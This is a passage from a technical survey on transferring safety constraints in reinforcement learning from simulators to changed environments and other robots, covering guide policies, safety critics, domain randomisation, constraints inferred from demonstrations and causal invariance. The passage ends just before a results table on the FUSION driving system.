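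Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses where a robot drives to a goal past hazards and fragile vases. The simplest course has one fixed hazard. The second has four hazards and four vases in fixed places, with a goal that moves between episodes. In the third, eight hazards, a vase and the goal all move. Each unsafe interaction counts as 1 toward a limit, set at 5, 8 and 25 for the three courses in order, over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The guide trained on the same courses without goals and earned a reward for distance moved, so that it would explore instead of standing still.

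The student also earns a bonus for imitating the guide, and the bonus grows when the student is unsafe. In the more successful version, the student starts each episode in control, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe interaction for the rest of the episode. This version stayed within its budget throughout training on all three courses. The only other method to do so used an expert policy already trained on the target task, and its final policy was not safe without the expert.

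Agents that learned from scratch broke the limits early on, and on the hardest course they never became safe. Yang and colleagues also trained agents to be safe on a course without the task reward, then added the reward and let them continue learning. Apart from one method on the simplest course, these agents did no better than those that started from scratch. The new reward had trained them out of their safe behavior, so they wrongly dropped a constraint even though the hazards had not changed. The guide kept its safe behavior because its policy was frozen.

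These results are good evidence for keeping a separate, fixed guide, but they don't cover changed physics, because the source and target had the same physics by design. The theorem also covers only the guide acting alone, while in training the student is in control until something unsafe happens. That is acceptable when the budget allows several minor collisions, but not for a hazard that must never occur, because the guide takes over only after the first unsafe event.

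### A range of possible targets

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the assumption that the physics stays the same. The target's dynamics may be anything in a set U, as long as the set is bounded, meaning that no two members differ by more than some fixed amount. Their theorem states that there is a margin δ such that any guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator's is also safe under all dynamics in U. The proof goes as follows:

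1. Take each possible target in U and compress it with the cost-preserving mapping, so that it has the same states as the simulator.
2. Measure how far each compressed target is from the simulator, and let δ be the largest of these distances. It is finite because U is bounded.
3. Suppose the guide is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator's. Every compressed target is within that distance, so the guide is safe in all of them.
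4. Compression preserves expected cost, so the guide is also safe in the targets themselves, provided that the source budget is no larger than the target budget.

The second step is difficult because calculating δ requires the target dynamics, which are unknown while the guide is training. The margin can also be large even when the range of possible targets is narrow. If the target's crash risk is between 4% and 5%, the possible targets differ by at most one percentage point, but a simulator with a 1% risk is up to four points away, so the guide has to be safe at every risk up to 5%. The driving policy from the crash example stays within its budget of 2 only at risks up to about 2.8%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its safety.

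A policy that does nothing often passes easily. A parked robot hits nothing at any mass or friction, so it is safe throughout U, but a student learns nothing useful from it. Zubia et al. point this out and, like Yang et al., reward the guide for moving.

To make the guide more robust, they disturb its actions during training, hoping that a disturbed action resembles the effect of different physics. One method mixes random noise into each action, a second mixes in the actions of an adversary that tries to raise the cost, and a third rewards the guide for varying its own actions. Stronger disturbance should make the guide safe over a wider margin, but a formula linking the two exists only in special cases, so an engineer generally can't calculate how much noise a given δ requires.

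Zubia and colleagues ran their tests on three courses like those in the earlier work. They varied the robot's mass and friction from half to one and a half times their original values, in 64 combinations. The table gives the guide's expected cost in the worst combination and, after the slash, its average over all 64.

| Course | Budget | No noise | 12% random noise | 29% random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
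| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 / 317 | 874 / 438 | 3.2 / 0.1 |
| 5 moving hazards | 8 | 863 / 269 | 843 / 179 | 96 / 18 |
| 8 moving hazards, 8 moving vases | 25 | 537 / 89 | 90 / 34 | 859 / 168 |

The clearest result is in the first column, where a guide that had learned to be safe in one simulator became a constraint that fit badly when the mass and friction changed, even though the hazards looked the same. Noise helped a lot in some cases and made things worse in others. Each figure comes from a single batch of guides, so Zubia and his co-authors warn against reading a trend into the noise levels. Only two of the guides they list were within budget in every combination, both on the easiest course.

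The guide's own safety was also a poor predictor of the student's. The measure is the safety jump-start, which compares a guided student's cost in its first round of training with that of a student learning from scratch. On the one-hazard course, the guide with 29% noise never had an expected cost above 3.2. Yet a student with a randomised policy had a cost 195% higher with this guide than without one in the worst combination, though its cost was 19% lower on average over all combinations. Students with deterministic policies, which trained with a lot of added noise, mostly did better than unguided ones even in their worst combination.

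A likely reason is that the student controls the robot first. By the time the guide takes over, the robot may be moving too fast or be too close to a hazard. A cautious guide would never have reached such a state, so it would not have learned to escape it. The 195% is also a worst-case figure, so it may exaggerate the problem.

The one clear success was on the five-hazard course, with mass increased to 1.5 times the original and friction halved. A student with a hardened guide was safe almost from the start of training and earned more reward early on than a student with an ordinary guide.

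### Safety critics and disagreeing simulators

An earlier approach, by Srinivasan and colleagues, transfers a safety critic, which estimates how risky an action is, instead of a policy. The critic rules out risky actions before the robot takes them, so it can prevent the first failure, whereas Yang and colleagues' guide reacts after a failure happens. If every action the robot considers is too risky, the robot takes the least risky one.

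The proof of safety requires four strong assumptions. The critic's estimates must be exact, and the practice data must cover every state and action that the robot meets later. Every safe state must have a safe way out, and any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above some minimum. The first two assumptions again require practice to resemble the target. Srinivasan and colleagues did not rely on any of the four in their experiments.

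In those experiments, a simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s and then learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of attempts with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task between two lava pits, the robot fell into a pit only 1% of the time. The critic also helped when the researchers increased the friction under the robot's feet. However, they changed little else about the physics and did not test a real robot.

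As and colleagues did use real robots. Their method, SPiDR, starts from domain randomisation, the common practice of training one policy across many simulators with different physical properties. They first prove a limit on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average gap

The gap is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that the simulator predicts and those that actually occur, measured in units such as metres. L is the most that expected cost can change per unit of distance between states. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large cost.

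Nobody can measure the gap before deployment, so SPiDR uses its disagreement penalty instead. At each training step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. The penalty is the variance of their predictions multiplied by a constant λ.

This works only if the simulators disagree strongly wherever they are wrong. A proof by As and colleagues shows that disagreement bounds the gap when the real dynamics are close to the average simulator, apart from a remaining error that disagreement can't detect. They also show how a small error can break a limit under plain domain randomisation. Suppose every simulator gives action A a 51% chance of leading to a costly state and action B a 50% chance, and the budget allows at most 51%. In reality the chances are 52% and 51%. If A earns more reward, the policy chooses A and exceeds the budget. All the simulators share the same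 error, so comparing them can't reveal it.

The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car's safety cost depended on how hard it hit obstacles and whether it left the arena, and the Go1's on whether any joint came close to the end of its range. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation stayed within their cost limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both real robots. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limits on both. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, so the results are good evidence about average costs but weak evidence about rare accidents.

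Simpler kinds of caution did not work as well. On the real car, training with a budget of zero still produced a policy that broke the limit, because the learning algorithm never found one that met it. In a simulated version of the car, widening the range of throttle settings during training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomisation safe either, because the training simulators left out how the tyres interact with the ground, and no throttle setting can make up for that.

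### Evidence from the target

The guarantees so far require engineers to assume the size of the gap between the simulator and the changed environment, but in some machines they can measure part of it. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) consider a drone whose policy trains on a simplified model in which the drone tilts to any commanded angle at once, whereas a real drone lags behind its commands. They prove that the probability of staying safe falls by at most an amount that depends on this lag and on how much the commands vary. They also warn that as a model gets less accurate, limits on total expected cost degrade gradually, but a requirement never to leave a safe area may fail abruptly. For example, a drone that just clears a wall in the simplified model can hit it if its response lags even slightly.

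Data from the target environment can also narrow the gap. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the policy uses an estimate of the real environment's properties. Its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most a constant times the error in that estimate, so the largest possible excess shrinks to zero as the error does.

A third option is a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to a training procedure, not to a particular policy in a particular environment. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy before it acts, using records from an older policy that already runs safely in the target environment. It reweights those records to match what the new policy would have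 done.

Suppose the old policy sends 90% of vehicles by road and 10% over a shortcut, and the new one would send half each way. Each shortcut trip in the records then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each road trip counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. If 1% of road trips and 20% of shortcut trips end in a crash, the reweighted crash rate is 10.5%, which is the rate the new policy would produce. Dejavu uses this reweighting to calculate an upper confidence limit on the expected cost, and approves the new policy only if that limit is within the budget.

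Operators update policies repeatedly, so a 5% chance of error at every update would soon add up. Dejavu therefore divides a single error allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, with a lifetime allowance of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. A bad simulator produces worse candidates, which need more data to pass or never pass, but it can't weaken this guarantee.

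But Dejavu needs a policy that is already safe in the target environment, so it doesn't help an operator choose the first one. Operators also can't use it to approve actions that the old policy never takes, such as a forbidden shortcut, because the records contain no such trips to reweight. They can therefore use it to approve changes that stay within an inherited rule, but not to justify dropping the rule.

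### What caution costs

A policy that protects against many possible target environments gives up some performance in the actual one. In the lava task of Srinivasan and colleagues, the robot crosses the narrow bridge between the pits when its risk threshold is 20%, but takes the long way round when the threshold is 5%. In another task, where a simulated hand had to turn a cube without dropping it, the hand with the critic dropped the cube least often but was worse at turning it than a hand without one.

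The penalty in SPiDR can fall on states that a task requires. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, As and colleagues found that disagreement between simulators was generally highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push has very different results. The upright position is also the goal. In a related balancing task, the value of λ that kept every test within the limit lowered the reward.

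Safe policies do not always perform worse. On the real Go1, SPiDR's policy did about as well as the unsafe one. On the race car it did better, because the unsafe policy drove too fast and overshot its target. In the simulator, most of Zubia et al.'s hardened guides also earned about the same reward as the unhardened ones, but those with the strongest rewards for varied actions learned no useful policy.

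Nobody knows in advance how much caution a target needs, so it makes sense to start with too much and reduce it as evidence accumulates. On the real robot, As and colleagues do this by hand, starting with the largest plausible λ and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that automates the process by starting with a cautious policy and continuing to learn in the target environment. On real hardware, the method reached about twice the starting policy's reward and met the safety limit throughout. The starting policy was therefore safe but stricter than necessary, and it took further learning on the real robot to find out by how much.

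## Constraints learned from demonstrations and given to other robots

An engineer can also transfer only the constraint, without the old policy, and let the new robot work out its own way of obeying it. If nobody has written the constraint down, a program may be able to infer it from demonstrations, which are records of someone doing the task safely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field, often shortened to inverse constraint learning, as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow.

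*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quickest way to the goal, but a lion is standing on it. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion takes the lower bridge, while an expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. A program can infer from the expert's slower route that the lower bridge is off limits, even without information about the lion.

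The inference depends on knowing what the expert was trying to achieve, so most methods need the reward as well as the demonstrations. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use a loop that works roughly like this:

1. Start with a guess at the constraint, for example that nothing is off limits.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess.
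3. Compare the policy with the demonstrations, and raise the cost of whatever the policy does more often than the demonstrator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that works best on demonstrations held back for checking.

The loop provably finds a constraint under which a policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe, if the true constraint is among the candidates. This result applies to the original task in the original environment.

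The loop treats behaviour as suspect if it would have brought a higher reward but the demonstrator avoided it. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove that this is right when the demonstrator is optimal, because the demonstrator would have chosen any behaviour with a higher reward unless it broke a constraint. Their method uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict the results of small variations on each demonstration, and it treats those with higher rewards as violations. On five simulated control tasks, the resulting policies had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those from the main competing method, which also needs records of possibly unsafe behaviour. But real demonstrators miss good options, so a method that assumes they are optimal may forbid safe ones.

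### Decision-tree rules for two robots and two tasks

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) tested what happens when a learned constraint is applied to another robot or task. Their method, which differs from the loop above, describes each moment of a demonstration by the robot's velocity and acceleration and by 16 readings of how close hazards are in each direction. A decision tree then finds ranges of these values that enclose the demonstrations, and anything outside those ranges counts as a violation.

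This forbids far too much, so the method prunes the rules. It trains a new agent with a penalty of 1 for each violation and deletes any rule that the agent almost never breaks. The reasoning is that an agent seeking reward will keep violating a real constraint, whereas a rule it almost never breaks probably covers places with no reward to gain.

The rules that remain are readable, so an engineer can sometimes spot a bad one before transferring it. For example, the method learned a minimum forward speed of 20.67 (presumably in metres per second, or about 74 km/h) from recorded traffic on German motorways. That minimum is too high for a traffic jam or a town street. Another rule pushes the car out of the right-hand lane, which Baert and his co-authors doubt is desirable.

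The transfer test used two simulated robots. The Point robot turns and moves forwards or backwards. The Car robot has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate to steer. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a location, and in the Push task, it pushes a box to one. Both tasks have hazards to avoid. Each cell gives the reward and, after the slash, the true cost from hazards, both averaged over ten runs.

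| Source of the constraint | Point, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

Transfer worked best between different robots doing the same task, but even there the results were mixed. In the Goal task, Point kept 88% of its reward with Car's constraint, but its cost rose by 47%. With Point's constraint, Car's cost hardly changed, but its reward fell to a third. The Push constraints transferred between robots with little change, but every reward in that task is close to zero, so this isn't much of a success.

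Changing the task did more damage because the constraints no longer fit. Goal constraints were too lenient in Push, where they roughly doubled the cost for the same robot. Push constraints were too strict in Goal, where Point's cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5 but its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5.

The hazards are equally harmful in both tasks, so the misfit comes from what the demonstrations happened to contain. The Push demonstrations were also poor, because current methods struggle to learn that task even with the true constraints. A cost-based bisimulation metric compares environments, so it would probably show little difference between the two tasks for the same robot and miss the fault in the learned rule. A distribution-shift detector would probably detect that a robot in the Goal task moves differently from the Push demonstrations, but it couldn't determine whether the new movements were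 dangerous or just missing from the data.

### A corridor that nobody uses

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a desk. The route through the hall takes 20 seconds and the route through a corridor takes 30. The demonstrator always uses the hall. This record is consistent with both "nothing is off limits" and "never enter the corridor". If the desk then moves to the far end of the corridor, the robot will enter the corridor under the first constraint but not under the second.

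Suppose also that, before seeing any demonstrations, an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the corridor is dangerous. The demonstrator would take the hall whether or not the corridor was dangerous, so the chance stays at 10% however many demonstrations the engineer sees. If the corridor were instead the quicker route, and a demonstrator who knew it was safe would take the hall only 2% of the time, a single trip through the hall would raise the chance of danger to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85%.

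Whether this matters depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If wrongly entering the corridor is 100 times as bad as wrongly avoiding it, the threshold for staying out is about 1%, and the robot should stay out at both 10% and 85%. If wrongly entering is only twice as bad, the threshold is a third, and the robot should enter at 10% but stay out at 85%.

Several constraints can explain the same expert equally well, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*. This is the identification problem, and learning methods differ in which constraint they choose. Kim and his co-authors explain that when a learner tries every reachable state, the learning loop tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, which would rule out the slow corridor. In the theory of Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025),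 in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an unused action gets extra cost only if it would have been profitable, which would allow the corridor. An operator who inherits a learned constraint therefore needs to know how the method treats places the demonstrator had no reason to visit.

Demonstrations may also omit an action because the demonstrator was unable to perform it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) gives the example of a joystick that moves a robot arm only in a plane, although the arm can move in more dimensions. Movements out of the plane would be missing from every demonstration, even if they were safe.

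### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrating a delivery to the far end of the corridor might help identify the constraint when more demonstrations of the original delivery don't. Kim and his co-authors therefore pool demonstrations from several tasks that share the same dynamics and constraint. In the loop, they train one policy per task and look for a single constraint that fits all the tasks.

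The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that had different starts and goals. The robot could walk through walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty of 1. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Pooling the demonstrations before learning recovered most of the real walls, because a route from one task showed that a wall suspected from another task wasn't there.

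Kim and his co-authors give two conditions under which the shared constraint is safe on unseen tasks. The first is enough to recover the true constraint exactly, except for its scale. It requires as many distinct demonstrators as there are state-action combinations, so a world with 20 states and 5 actions needs 100. Each demonstrator must be optimal, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must keep each one from earning a higher reward. Kim and his co-authors call these assumptions strong, and it is hard to imagine meeting them outside a toy world.

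The second condition is more practical. It requires enough training tasks, and the training and future tasks must be independent draws from the same distribution. The average violation on new tasks is then at most slightly higher than the demonstrators'. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many training tasks. But the guarantee covers only the average. If one delivery in 1,000 goes past an open stairwell and none of the training tasks did, the robot may still fall down the stairs, because such a rare failure barely changes the average.

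### New rewards and new dynamics

CoCoRL, a method from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), learns constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It describes each demonstrated policy by its average totals for features such as speed and crashes. Suppose one safe driver averages 4 seconds of speeding per trip and no tailgating, and another averages no speeding and 2 seconds of tailgating. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 2 seconds of speeding and 1 second of tailgating. This mixture must also be safe, because its expected cost lies between those of the two drivers.

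CoCoRL allows any policy whose feature totals match those of some mixture of the demonstrations. Lindner et al. prove that this is the largest set of policies guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The argument also holds under new dynamics if the features capture the hazard and the constraints weigh each feature the same way. The robot has to find a policy with acceptable totals in the target environment rather than just repeat the demonstrators' actions.

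"Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards" tests changes in reward and dynamics separately. It compares its method, CoCoRL, with an idealised form of imitation that stores the demonstrators' policies and picks the best one for the new reward. In small gridworlds, both methods were safe when the goals moved. To test a change in dynamics, the researchers used demonstrations in which 20% of moves were random, then removed the randomness. CoCoRL remained safe, but the imitated policies violated the constraints, even though the new environment was more predictable.

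The second test used a simulated road intersection. When the demonstrations contained only left and right turns and the new task was to go straight on, imitation did much worse than CoCoRL. When aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones, imitation became unsafe and CoCoRL stayed safe. When neither the task nor the drivers changed, imitation got a higher reward, partly because the idealised version never has to search for a policy. CoCoRL needed around 200 demonstrations to get a high reward. When its search found no acceptable policy, the car stopped before the intersection, which counts as safe in this simulator but wouldn't on a motorway.

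Kim and his co-authors object that CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and can only replay mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. This is true if the features record every state and action separately. With a few broad features, as at the intersection, a policy can do something new as long as its feature totals are acceptable, which is presumably how the car could go straight on. But somebody has to choose features that leave out nothing dangerous.

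### Learned costs and corrected rewards

A program can store a constraint learned from demonstrations as a separate cost or as a correction to the reward that penalizes going where the demonstrator didn't. Yue and her co-authors compared the two in 2025 and found the correction simpler to learn. Their upper limit on the number of samples needed is larger for a separate cost by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

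The correction transfers less well, as one of their examples shows. In the source, a path through an unsafe state is worth 2 and a safe path is worth 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. Any penalty above 1 on the unsafe state explains this choice. Suppose the program learns a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the unsafe path's value to 0.5, so the robot avoids it. In the target, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same penalty lowers the unsafe path's value only to 1, so the robot takes it. With a hard constraint that forbids the state, the robot would still avoid that path, however large the reward.

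Their experiments in four gridworlds are consistent with this. From source to target, the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. In the targets, the corrected rewards led to unsafe policies, while the learned costs led to policies with no violations and about the same reward as the expert's.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a learned reward carries over to new dynamics and constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. A reward that includes a safety penalty generally doesn't meet this condition. Lindner and his co-authors also saw many more violations at the intersection when they combined a learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

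So learned costs seem better to transfer, but Yue et al.'s guarantee covers only actions that break the constraint and would increase reward in both environments. It doesn't cover the slow corridor, because nobody in the source environment had a reason to enter it. The guarantee also requires a hard constraint. If the budget allows some cost, new dynamics can lower a harmful action's cost enough to fit within it. Even then, a learned cost works better than a corrected reward when the reward changes.

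### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's body

Even a perfectly learned constraint may depend on the demonstrator's body as well as the hazard. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. For example, a safe driver never hits a tree and never gets so close to one at high speed that a crash is inevitable. The demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so the learned constraint forbids both.

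They confirmed this with a simulated car-like robot that had to steer around a circular obstacle. One version could change speed and direction quickly and the other could not. From about 200 demonstrations, the program learned a larger forbidden area for the sluggish version, although the obstacle was the same.

In the earlier braking example, a vehicle travelling at 8.3 m/s needs 17.5 m to stop on snow and 5 m on the original dry road. A constraint learned on snow forbids being within 17.5 m of a wall at that speed, which is needlessly strict on the dry road. A constraint learned on the dry road forbids only the last 5 m. A vehicle on snow can still use the dry-road constraint safely if it plans ahead with its own braking distance, because it must then start braking 17.5 m away to stay out of the forbidden states. If it only checks at each moment whether it is violating the constraint, it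 can arrive 5 m from the wall at 8.3 m/s and hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

For future work, Qadri and his co-authors suggest learning a constraint from several bodies and forbidding only what all of them avoid. The resulting constraint should closely match the hazard itself. A robot using it would have to plan ahead, because the constraint would no longer include any braking distance.

Another option is to learn, from the start, a constraint that doesn't depend on the robot's body. Anwar and his co-authors learned the constraint that a four-legged robot must not go more than 3 units backwards, using only position because the other measurements were specific to that robot. They then gave the constraint to a Point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, and both matched an expert's performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade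 so much that the robots earned less reward than one that ignored the constraint.

*Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) presents a system for robot arms that generates its constraints from a description of the task, such as keeping a cup upright, and uses the shape of the arm only when planning the movement. To switch to a different arm, the researchers changed only the robot model in the planner. The new arm succeeded in 75% of trials without constraints and 68% with them. With constraints, it did worse than the original arm mostly because of one task, in which its thicker parts were hard to fit through a slim handle.

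Both approaches rely on a person to decide which features describe the hazard and which describe the robot. Position was enough to define a boundary on the floor, but a braking limit would also need to account for speed and grip. Methods based on causal invariance try to find such features from data.

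## Causal invariance in driving policies for unseen roads

An engineer knows from physics that stopping distance depends on speed and grip, not on the colour of the road. A program that has only driving records must infer this from them and can get it wrong. Suppose careful drivers drive at 8.3 m/s on a dry road and 4.4 m/s on snow. They stop in 5 m on both surfaces, so in the records speed seems to make no difference to stopping distance. A vehicle that drives at 8.3 m/s on snow needs 17.5 m to stop.

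### Structural causal models

A structural causal model separates what happened to occur together from what would happen if someone made a change. As Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) define it in *External Validity*, the model consists of

- background variables that come from outside the model, with a probability distribution over them;
- the variables of interest, such as speed and stopping distance;
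- a function for each variable of interest, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background variables.

For the careful drivers, the functions could be

friction = f(weather)
speed = h(friction, driver)
stopping distance = speed²/(2 × friction × 9.81) + random error

Each function represents a mechanism, and the model assumes that a mechanism stays the same unless something intervenes on it. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(speed = 8.3) removes the drivers' habit of slowing down on snow but keeps the physics. The model gives a stopping distance of 17.5 m on snow, although no careful driver recorded such a stop.

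In these terms, a new environment is the old one with some mechanisms changed. Repainting changes the mechanism for colour and snow changes the mechanism for friction, but neither changes how stopping distance depends on friction.

### Invariant causal prediction

A program can use this stability to find the causes of an outcome. The method, invariant causal prediction, comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It needs records from several environments, but nobody has to know what differs between them. It works as follows:

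1. List every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome's relation to those variables is the same in every environment. A quick version fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and spread everywhere.
3. Discard the sets that fail, and keep only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

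The table shows four braking tests, leaving out measurement error.

| Test | Colour | Friction | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original road | Dark | 0.7 | 8.3 m/s | 5.0 m |
| Original road, driven slowly | Dark | 0.7 | 6.0 m/s | 2.6 m |
| Same road, painted white | White | 0.7 | 8.3 m/s | 5.0 m |
| Snow | White | 0.2 | 8.3 m/s | 17.5 m |

The three variables, speed, friction and colour, form eight possible sets. The empty set fails because the stopping distances differ. Speed alone fails because stopping from 8.3 m/s takes 5.0 m on one road and 17.5 m on another. A speed limit alone is inadequate for the same reason when friction varies. Friction alone fails because two different distances occur at a friction of 0.7. Colour fails by itself, with speed (the distances differ between the two white roads) and with friction (they differ between the two dark tests). Only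 speed with friction and all three variables together pass. The result is the variables these two sets share, speed and friction.

The last step is necessary because colour is in one of the sets that pass. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, the direct causes are the only minimal set that passes, but larger sets can pass too. A designer who accepted the first set that passed might keep colour in the rule, and a coat of paint could then make the vehicle stop applying its speed limit.

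If each test has a 5% error rate, the result contains only true causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the set of true causes passes its own test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no variable outside it can be in every set that passes. Peters and his co-authors checked this in 100 simulated settings with 1,000 data sets each. Their method stayed within the 5% limit, while each alternative wrongly selected a variable at least 40% of the time in some settings.

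This guarantee limits the risk of including false causes, but safety also depends on finding the true ones, which it does not ensure. Without the snow test in the table, speed alone would pass, and the method would return only speed. Speed is a cause, but a rule based on it alone is the fixed limit of 8.3 m/s, which is too high for snow. The method therefore offers some protection against dropping a rule because of an irrelevant change, but none against keeping a rule that ignores a relevant one.

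The number of sets also doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables give more than a million sets. In a study of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues therefore narrowed the candidates to ten for each gene and tested sets of at most three, which left 176 sets per gene.

### When the causes form a bisimulation

Bisimulation also ignores irrelevant details, and under some conditions the two approaches keep the same variables. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, study environments that look different but share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, such as a kitchen with new wallpaper where a robot washes dishes. They prove that if a program keeps exactly the variables that affect the reward, directly or through later states, any two states that match on those variables are bisimilar in all the environments.

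The indirect causes matter because harm takes time to develop. With cost in place of reward, the cost of hitting a pedestrian depends on the gap between the pedestrian and the vehicle. The next gap depends on speed, and the next speed under braking depends on friction, so the program has to keep all three. To find them, it runs invariant causal prediction on the cost, then on each cause it finds, until it finds no new ones.

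The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each observation is enough to identify the underlying state.
- Variables affect one another only from one time step to the next.
- Each environment intervenes on a single variable, which must not be a direct or indirect cause of the reward.

The restriction to variables that don't cause the reward is in an appendix. Paint meets this restriction, but snow doesn't because it changes friction, a cause of the cost. Zhang and her co-authors note that the method still finds the right variables in such a case, but states that match on them may no longer be bisimilar across environments.

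This restriction also makes it harder for the search to find causes. If the roads differ only in paint and people drive the same way on all of them, stopping distances have the same distribution everywhere. The empty set then passes, so the method returns nothing. The program needs roads with different friction to discover that friction matters, but the theorem excludes such roads. Varying the starting conditions or the driving style can help, because it changes the values of the causes without changing their mechanisms, but someone has to arrange this variation.

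The simplest experiment used an environment with three variables, the third of which copied the second with a delay. The researchers varied the random noise on all three, and the method correctly kept the first two. When the researchers forced the third variable to new values, a predictor that used only the first two had no extra error, while the error of a predictor that used all three could grow without limit.

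Camera images don't come with a list of variables to test, so Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each image into two parts, one that predicts rewards and later states and one that holds everything else. They trained a second network to identify the environment from the predictive part, and penalised the first network when the identification was accurate. On a simulated running robot, this method predicted movement against new background colours better than three alternatives. With new camera angles, its errors grew, but more slowly than those of the other methods. In another task, a cart had to swing a pole upright. The researchers added a misleading input equal to a true measurement multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The method lost much less performance than standard training.

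None of these tests changed the physics, and the penalty could backfire if one did. Friction is a good clue to whether a road is snowy, so the penalty would push a network trained on dry and snowy roads to discard information about friction. The need to predict how the vehicle moves would push it to keep that information, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

### FUSION in denser traffic

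*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents FUSION, a driving system that combines causal modelling and bisimulation. It learns entirely from recorded trips. Its inputs are the vehicle's own state and route, 240 laser distance readings and a bird's-eye image of the road.

The first component is a causal world model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes the recent steps of a trip as input and predicts the next state and action, as well as the reward and cost still to come. In the causal model, each variable depends only on its direct causes at earlier steps. Lin and his co-authors infer those causes, rather than specifying them, from the network's attention weights, which show how heavily it weights each input.

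The second component, causal bisimulation learning, trains the network to represent two traffic scenes as similar when they have similar rewards, costs and next states. Its on-policy bisimulation metric adds the difference in cost to the difference in reward, so the two can't cancel out. However, a large difference in reward can still hide a small difference in cost.

The training data were 2,000 trips on six types of road in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The drivers were rule-based programs, some more aggressive than others. A collision or leaving the road added 1 to the trip's cost and ended the trip. Speeding added 0.02 per step for each km/h above 40. The cost limit was 1 per trip.

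One test used ordinary traffic, and the other used traffic 1.5 times as dense as in the training data, along with different types of roadblocks. Each cell gives the reward, the cost and the share of trips that reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road, averaged over five training runs.

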